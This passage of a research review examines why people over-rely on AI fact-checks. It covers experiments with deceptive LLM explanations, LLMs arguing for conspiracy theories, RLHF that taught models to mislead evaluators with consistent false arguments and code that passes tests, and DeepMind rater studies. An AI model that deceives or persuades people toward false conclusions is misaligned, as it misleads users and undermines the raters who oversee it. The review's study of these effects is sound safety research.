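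People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. In every condition with help, they were on average more than 60% confident in their wrong judgements, and people given passages were more confident than people given explanations, whether they were right or wrong. A little more encouragingly, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* that crowd workers followed wrong AI labels but felt less sure when they did.

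Later experiments confirm that contradictions help people reject wrong answers. Of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues showed for wrong answers, three contained contradictions. People relied on the answers with contradictory explanations less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Three explanations is a small sample, but Recchia and colleagues saw much the same in conversation. They reviewed 72 exchanges in which someone answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

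An explanation can also expose an error when the reader can check its reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. With an LLM's explanations, they corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, more than with any other kind of help in the experiment. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. An LSAT question contains the text needed to answer it, so readers can check the explanation against that text. The people judging the claim about Joe Torre had no such text.

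### When explanations stop contradicting themselves

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but some later models have also contradicted themselves. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined models including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini as they judged whether computer code met its requirements. It found that some of their reasons contradicted their verdicts, and that asking for more detailed reasons did not fix this.

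*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared wrong solutions from LLMs of different abilities and found that those from stronger models contained fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer. Other LLMs, acting as checkers, were more likely to accept such answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult mathematics problems, AI checkers caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than mistakes by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these checkers was a person, but people who rely on contradictions to spot errors would presumably have the same difficulty.

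Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact. The models caught 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. A fact-check can leave out the one sentence that matters and still be accurate and consistent in everything it includes.

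A rough calculation from Si and colleagues' figures suggests that accuracy on claims the AI got wrong would have been about 21% rather than 35% if its self-contradictory explanations had been coherent and everyone who caught the contradictions had believed the explanations instead. A better model would also be wrong less often. Suppose it gave the correct verdict on 90% of claims, and people still judged 87% of those correctly. Their overall accuracy would then be about 80%, higher than in any of the five conditions, but they would accept nearly four out of five of the AI's remaining mistakes.

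## False explanations written or trained to convince

The wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment were ordinary mistakes by ChatGPT. In other experiments, researchers have told an LLM to defend the wrong answer, or trained one by rewarding it for convincing people. Readers usually can't tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, since both may be written with the same confidence. But the deliberate falsehoods in these experiments were more frequent and often better argued than ordinary mistakes, so the results need some adjusting before they apply to an assistant built to be honest.

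### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately had GPT-3 write explanations for wrong verdicts. They gave it a headline and let it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They ranked the results automatically, checked the best ones by hand, and kept 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 called this true and described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology".

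The 589 American participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their rating. The answer was only a verdict for 289 of them and included an explanation for the other 300. About half the verdicts were wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

The table gives the average final ratings implied by the paper's main regression.

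| What people saw | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Correct verdict and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

The last column works like truth discernment on a rating scale. People who saw a wrong verdict could barely tell true headlines from false ones, and those who also saw an explanation believed the false ones slightly more than the true ones. The verdict cut the difference in belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation cut it by another 0.50.

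Danry and colleagues describe the explanation's effect as larger than this, writing that it lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points (p = 0.0001). But that coefficient adds the 0.50 points that explanations took away when the verdict was wrong to the 0.22 points they added when it was right. Belief in true headlines with a wrong verdict was only 0.25 points lower with an explanation than without.

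After a deceptive explanation, people's ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate than their first ratings. Accuracy here means how close a rating came to the truth, so this figure is not comparable with the 14-point fall that Si and colleagues found in the share of correct answers.

The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones (by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones). This doesn't show that false arguments are more convincing than true ones, because someone who has already rated a headline correctly has little to change after an honest explanation, while a deceptive one gives her a reason to change her rating.

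Another 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines. A wrong verdict alone led them to rate false statements (3.48) well above true ones (2.43), and explanations made no significant difference. Perhaps people have so little to go on with trivia that they accept a bare verdict. At least one item looks mislabelled. The experiment's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and gives as its deceptive explanation that the box is bright orange, which is correct.

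An honest assistant would be wrong much less than half the time. If people reacted to each kind of answer as they did here, adding explanations to verdicts would improve their judgement of headlines overall when the AI was right more than about 69% of the time (0.50 / 0.72). This threshold is rough because the estimates behind it are uncertain. An assistant with 90% accuracy would be well above it, but its explanations would still make its errors more harmful than bare verdicts would.

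### Faulty logic and personal traits

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid one, the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. The explanation about the bus tour is invalid, since Planned Parenthood could have run such a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza".

When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, people believed the headline about 0.23 points less if the explanation's logic was invalid (underlying interaction −0.35, p = 0.02). When the explanation attacked a true headline, validity made no difference. It may be easier to make people doubt something than believe it. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot logical flaws, which might help a little with false headlines but wouldn't help against a valid argument based on an invented fact.

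People who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were no better than others at resisting the AI's wrong verdicts. People who trusted the AI more followed its wrong verdicts more, and explanations didn't strengthen this link. But people reported their trust after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how much they had followed the AI.

The paper's regression gives little support for its suggestion that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more easily misled by deceptive explanations of false headlines. The relevant terms add up to almost no relation between self-rated knowledge and belief in those headlines (−0.05 points per standard deviation). When true headlines came with a deceptive explanation of why they were false, people who rated their knowledge higher believed the headlines somewhat more (+0.21).

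### Training on human approval

In theory, the way developers train most chatbots can produce persuasive errors even when nobody asks for deception. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an LLM's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which rewards answers that look right to people even if the answers are wrong.

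Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models with human feedback makes their errors harder to catch. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since it used small models from 2023 and its training had serious flaws. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program.

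| Task | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but those answers were barely more likely to be correct. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable, which fits what Si and colleagues' participants said about spotting errors. The trained programming model's faulty code often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

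*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, re-examined that paper's code. In the question-answering task, training had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, so about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the text the LLM received. The reward model received none of the passage. The LLM therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with a general reward model, full passages and a newer LLM, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

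They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The flaws they found in the programming task were milder. The training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's information was deliberately limited to imitate real evaluators, who can't check everything. The original paper doesn't mention this.

The human results still show that these particular arguments fooled people who had the passage in front of them, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. Chandna and colleagues still consider that risk plausible, and it could arise if a developer trained a fact-checker on ratings from people who hadn't read the sources. Like the flawed set-up, this would reward whatever sounded right. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded for actual correctness misled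 people far less often when it was wrong.

### Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

LLMs can also persuade people out of false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had LLMs argue for the theories, to test whether the persuasion had worked because the AI's claims were true.

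In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an LLM instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check judged 91% of the theories false. The table shows how much belief changed.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
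| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about equally effective at arguing for and against a false theory unless the researchers required accuracy. However, arguing against the theory produced large changes more often. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Conversations against a theory also reduced the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while conversations in favour raised that share by less than nine points, whichever model people talked to.

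People's impressions of the AI did not protect them from being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. But the false beliefs were easy to reverse. After a second conversation corrected the false statements, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started.

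When GPT-4o argued for a theory, telling it to be accurate reduced its false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. GPT-5.2 did the same without being told to be accurate. It mostly declined to promote the theories the researchers had asked it to argue for, and people who talked to it believed them 14 points less afterwards.

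These results mainly concern deliberate deception, since the researchers chose the conclusion and, in most experiments, let the models invent evidence. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations where the AI argued for a theory, belief rose by between 5 and 12 points, because the AI could select true facts that suggested the wrong conclusion. An honest assistant with a mistaken verdict could do the same by accident, and checking that each sentence in its explanation is true would not catch the error.

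### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with LLMs instructed to persuade them. The researchers also had an LLM check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. In a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

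The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made claims less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. That version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Training a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 points.

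The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Models can also be persuasive without being inaccurate. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

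These conversations were about political opinions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to fact-checking. Still, the results are a reason for developers not to judge a fact-checker by how far it changes people's minds. An easy way to improve that score is to add more claims, some of which will probably be wrong.

### Whether people learn to discount a misleading assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps misleading them. Each participant discussed five two-option questions with an AI, which always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The questions covered subjects such as physics and probability, and were hard enough that students in a trial got only 47% right.

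When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the reliable AI from the unreliable one, which was always wrong. The reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people hadn't learned to discount the unreliable AI.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers were paid for correct answers and knew that their chat partner might be unhelpful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, they chose it 88.6% of the time if it was right and 45.7% if it was wrong. Some would have chosen those answers anyway, but compared with people who took the quiz alone, they did better when Claude argued for right answers and worse when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders, who were paid for success,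 were nearly as effective with right answers (85.1%) but clearly less effective with wrong ones (35.4%).

Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story rarely gets the quick feedback that helped in Jones and colleagues' experiments. An honest assistant's errors would also be scattered among many correct answers, which should make them harder to learn from than the errors of an assistant that is always wrong.

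## Ten ways of showing an AI fact-check to human raters

The developers of an honest fact-checker still have to choose how much of its work people see. Si and colleagues compared a few options with small groups. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison of nine kinds of AI help and no help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with an explanation or a confidence level did worse than raters working alone. Raters who saw only sources did better than those working alone when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, but this advantage disappeared when the team repeated the test with raters who had more practice.

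AI companies use human ratings to train and evaluate their models, so a rater who copies an AI's mistakes can pass them on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The company would then gain little from having a person check the answer.

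### The sentences and the raters

The raters checked single sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an invented but typical example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each of the 1,918 sentences in the full set accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

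The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, and their only training was a short tutorial and a quiz. They worked in one-hour sessions and could search the web whether or not they had the AI's help. Being able to search makes the unassisted baseline harder to beat than in Si and colleagues' experiment, where people without help saw only the claim.

### How the AI checker reached a verdict

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It handled each sentence in five steps:

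1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim, with about five results per search.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations from the results, word for word.
4. It wrote a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations, and gave the claim a verdict.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

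An LLM's output varies from run to run, so the researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence. A program threw out runs that broke the format rules, for instance by citing no source, which left an average of about 33 runs per sentence. The AI's verdict was the majority verdict among those runs, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. Confidence could not fall below 50% because the checker used only two verdicts. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with about 60% confidence were right about 60% of the time.

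Raters with AI help saw only one run. A second model, trained on people's preferences between fact-checks, picked the highest-scoring run among those that agreed with the majority verdict. When the majority was wrong, raters saw the most appealing of several wrong fact-checks, which may have been more convincing than an ordinary chatbot's single attempt.

### Sending the unsure cases to people

In the first wave of ratings, nobody had AI help. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while the AI judged 87.7%. Taking the majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence raised the human figure to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix, but both are below the AI's.

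But people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3% (p = 0.006). Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote otherwise. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The whole gain comes from those 280 sentences, where the majority vote got about 30 more right than the AI did.

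The researchers chose 62% because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. They acknowledge that they should have set the cut-off on separate data. The gain doesn't depend on that exact cut-off, though, because a range of cut-offs below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone.

### The ten conditions compared

In the second wave, new groups of raters worked under ten conditions. The main comparison covered only the 280 low-confidence sentences, which are the ones people would have to judge under the rule. They are also a hard test for AI help, because the assistant was less accurate on them than people working alone.

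In the table, "quotations", "explanation" and "verdict" stand for what the paper calls evidence, reasoning and judgments. Raters who saw quotations could always see the search results too. The figures are averages for individual raters, and those marked "about" are estimates from the paper's overall scores or regression coefficients.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI-right sentences | AI-wrong sentences |
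|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and explanation | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, explanation and confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse (about 53%) |
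| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Quotations, explanation, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse (about 46%) |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). This is modest evidence, because the result would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Raters with quotations also did significantly better than those in the debate condition and those who saw a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than those in the other six conditions with help.

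### Which conditions caused overreliance

Overall accuracy can hide overreliance, as Bridgers warned in *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk given before the team had results to share. When raters saw quotations, an explanation and a verdict, their accuracy rose by about 15 points on sentences the AI had judged correctly and fell by about 16 on those it had misjudged (p < 0.001). The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy 2.5 points above the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. The overreliance is close to the 14 points Si and colleagues found with ChatGPT's explanations, but the evidence here is much stronger.

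Showing the AI's confidence did little to prevent this. Its confidence on these sentences never exceeded the low sixties, and the researchers had told raters to read that number as the percentage chance that the verdict was correct. Raters therefore knew that the AI was not much better than a coin toss, and many followed it anyway. They had also read several warnings that the AI could be wrong, including one above every fact-check.

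The paper concludes that raters over-rely on a verdict when it comes with either an explanation or a confidence level, but the results don't establish that a bare verdict is safer. With a verdict and confidence level, the fall on sentences the AI got wrong was only just significant (coefficient −0.356, p = 0.042). The falls in the three conditions in the middle of the table, including the bare verdict, were not significant, but the largest coefficient among them was almost the same (−0.343). The clearest difference is that the falls were much larger than these when raters saw a verdict and explanation together.

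Paying for accuracy did not remove the problem either. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049), so people probably tried harder. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw quotations, an explanation and a verdict did far worse on these sentences than those who had no help (p < 0.001). Based on the regression, raters who saw all three got only about 40% right. Perhaps they thought following the AI was the best way to earn the bonus.

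### Why quotations did better

With quotations, accuracy on sentences the AI got right rose from 71.3% to 79.3% (p = 0.009). On sentences the AI got wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. The study is too small to rule out a true loss of about five points on those sentences, but a fall as large as the one with explanations and verdicts is very unlikely.

Search results alone made no clear difference, although they contained the same quotations among other text. The AI seems to have helped by picking out the sentences that mattered. All nine kinds of help made raters slower than working alone. Search results slowed them the most, probably because there was more to read.

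Showing only quotations may not be best for every mix of claims. Compared with raters who saw only quotations, those who also saw an explanation and a verdict did about 7 points better on sentences the AI judged correctly and 19 points worse on those it got wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, quotations alone would be better whenever the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences in this comparison but on 87.7% of the full set. With ordinary claims, readers who saw the fuller fact-check might therefore judge more claims correctly overall, but also accept more of the AI's mistakes. Similarly, the paper reports that some fuller kinds of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, although accepting the AI's verdict on those sentences did better still.

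In the debate condition, raters saw two full fact-checks, one for each answer. Like Si and colleagues' contrastive explanations, the debates avoided significant overreliance but didn't help when the AI was right. The researchers had not trained the checker to argue both sides. The debates were also twice as long as the next longest version, so some raters may have ignored them.

### What counts as a wrong AI output

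Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in their measure of overreliance. They classed the AI's output as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, even when everything else in it was correct. Suppose the checker quotes a reliable page saying that phosphorus feeds algae, misreads it, and calls the sentence about fertilizers inaccurate. The verdict and explanation would push a rater towards a mistake, but the quotation alone would give a rater the right answer.

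This could explain why quotations did no harm on sentences the AI got wrong. Raters may have been good at judging doubtful evidence, or the evidence may have been good. The difference matters when the AI's search goes wrong, for instance by missing the one page that contradicts a claim, because quotations could then mislead people as badly as an explanation would. To find out, researchers would have to check which quotations pointed to the wrong answer and measure raters' accuracy separately in those cases.

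### Combining quotations with the confidence rule

The second wave had too few ratings of each sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers repeated the quotations condition with more people and collected an average of 6.4 ratings per sentence. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%.

When the researchers sent those 280 sentences to these raters and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The AI alone reached 87.7%, and the same rule with the first wave's unassisted votes reached 89.3%. Combining the AI with these raters left about 167 of the 1,918 sentences misjudged, compared with about 236 for the AI alone. This combination therefore achieved complementarity, which Si and colleagues had not found.

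It is less clear how much the quotations contributed to the last two points. The researchers opened the new experiment to all previous participants, so many raters probably had more practice than those in the first wave. Their majority vote also combined more ratings per sentence. A fair test of the quotations would use equally experienced raters and the same number of ratings per sentence.

### What changed with practised raters

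The third wave came closer to such a test. It covered all 1,918 sentences under four conditions: no help, quotations, and the two fullest versions of the AI's output. People from the earlier waves could take part again, and some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The researchers used about 3.6 ratings per sentence in every condition.

Raters without help now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they judged 74.1% correctly, up from 67.3% in the second wave. They did about as well alone as the second-wave raters had done with quotations.

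Quotations no longer made a significant difference on these sentences. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, did worse than raters without help, at 70.0% compared with 74.1% (p = 0.004). Without the confidence level, the full output made no significant difference. The confidence rule still worked, giving the following overall accuracy when combined with each group's majority vote:

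| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Raters without help | 90.3% |
| Raters with quotations | 90.5% |
| Raters with quotations, explanation and verdict | 89.3% |
| Raters with quotations, explanation, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters without help therefore achieved most of the gain that had earlier seemed to need AI quotations. According to the paper, AI help still improved people's own accuracy across the full set of sentences. But they didn't become more accurate than the AI, and the help didn't improve their accuracy on the difficult sentences that the rule assigned to them.

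Practice is a plausible explanation. Someone who has checked sentences for many hours has probably learned where to look, so quotations save her less effort, while a wrong verdict can still mislead her. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much practice people had, and the raters who came back may already have been keener or more able. Some may also have remembered sentences from an earlier wave, since the researchers reused the same set and let people join more than one experiment. That would have improved the scores of raters without help and made the AI's contribution look smaller.

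The same kind of help had different effects on a later group of raters from the same pool. Results from the second wave alone would have suggested that quotations help and that the full output is roughly harmless on average, while results from the third alone would have suggested that quotations don't help and that the fullest version does harm. Jain and colleagues conclude that help tested on one group of raters may not work for other raters, or for the same ones later. A single test with newcomers is therefore weak evidence about people who have used an assistant for months. Ordinary chatbot users may also develop differently from these raters, who practised in hour-long research sessions.

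### Whether the confidence rule works elsewhere

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that the choice of who judges each claim mattered more than showing people the AI's prediction. The experiment paid people for correctly classifying statements as true or false. The AI, GPT-4o, gave each statement a probability x of being true. If x is well calibrated, the AI's answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 90% when x is 0.9 or 0.1. The paper compares this with V(x), the probability that a person who has seen x classifies the statement correctly. To maximise accuracy, a person should decide only when V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x).

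When the AI was confident, V(x) was clearly lower, so people would have done better by copying the AI. They underused its predictions mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to accept confident predictions automatically and give people the uncertain cases along with the AI's probability, though hiding that probability made no significant difference. Seeing it helped significantly only when people had to decide every case, and a simpler three-level signal then worked about as well.

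This is underreliance, and it mostly concerns different cases from the overreliance found at Google DeepMind. Agarwal and colleagues found that people followed the AI too little when it was confident, and Jain and colleagues found that people followed it too much when it was unsure. People may not adjust their reliance enough to the AI's confidence, although the two experiments also differed in the claims people judged and in what they saw.

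The confidence rule may become less useful as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements of V(x) to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever model it came from.

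*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project that Jain also led, found little benefit with another recent model, GPT-5-mini, on more varied tasks. The questions covered science, long texts, searchable facts and deception. The researchers set the cut-offs on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which avoids the weakness in the earlier study. The best version of the rule was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

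People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, because it was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

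## Sources, stated doubt and two-sided debate as safeguards

A company can send doubtful claims to paid raters, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headline sees only the answer, so any safeguard has to be part of that answer. Researchers have tested showing sources, stating how sure the AI is, and having two AIs argue opposite sides. Sources and a first-person "I'm not sure" both helped people reject wrong answers and did little harm when the AI was right, while stating confidence as a percentage had little effect. Debate helped people more than a single AI adviser did, but that adviser was wrong half the time, and each session took about 11 minutes.

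### Evidence on the same page

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants recruited through Prolific each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an LLM's verdict, the LLM's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. The verdict was wrong for half the claims, and the certainty was below 50% for half. One group (69 people) also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another (70) saw an explanation of the LLM's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. The remaining 69 saw no explanation.

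Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The share who opened everything was 83% among people given no explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had first asked them to judge claims true or false, but in trial sessions people read the documents and ignored the AI. In the experiment, people used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference. People used 39.5% of wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation and 35.5% when they saw none.

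These results look better than those of Si and colleagues, whose participants had both passages and an explanation and still accepted 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. But choosing "do more research" is easier than working out the right answer, and it doesn't show that the person could have corrected the AI's error. People also chose it for about 27% of the correct verdicts, which in real use would take extra time and might make them less accurate if they never did the research. Because every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. It does suggest that an explanation does little extra harm when people can open the evidence with one click.

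The researchers had removed the publishers' names from the documents, and participants wished they had them. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format or its use of statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable.

### Links that few people open

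Most chatbots that give sources give links, which take more effort to check. In their experiment testing explanations on 308 people, Kim and colleagues also varied whether an answer came with three links. The AI got four of each person's eight questions wrong.

| What the answer contained | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
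| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Adding links to a bare answer raised accuracy by 10 points when the AI was wrong and, if anything, also raised it when the AI was right. The effect of links on agreement with the AI differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Most of the protection disappeared when an explanation came with the links. Compared with an explanation alone, links alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, links alone would be the better choice if the AI were right less than about 75% of the time, close to the 74% calculated earlier for quotations at Google DeepMind. Adding links to an explanation did no harm whether the AI was right or wrong, so there is little reason to leave them out of a chatbot that already explains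 its answers.

Accuracy on wrong answers was low throughout because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. No group in the main experiment worked without the AI, so the table compares forms of help but doesn't measure overreliance.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be due to differences in who chose to click. People took about twice as long on questions where they clicked a link, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

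These links were also better than many that chatbots provide. The researchers found that all of them led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong. Yet most people who opened one under a wrong answer still got the question wrong. Several participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier research that found people tend to trust answers with references even if those references are irrelevant or made up.

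Warren, Shklovski and colleagues got people to read far more by putting the source text on the page, but their participants were also paid to assess an AI and had up to five minutes per claim. Ordinary users are probably more likely to read a short quotation beside the verdict than a link.

### What a percentage tells the reader

An AI can also warn readers that it may be wrong by giving a percentage ("85% confident"), an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") or a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."). The percentage is the most precise, but people disagree about what it means.

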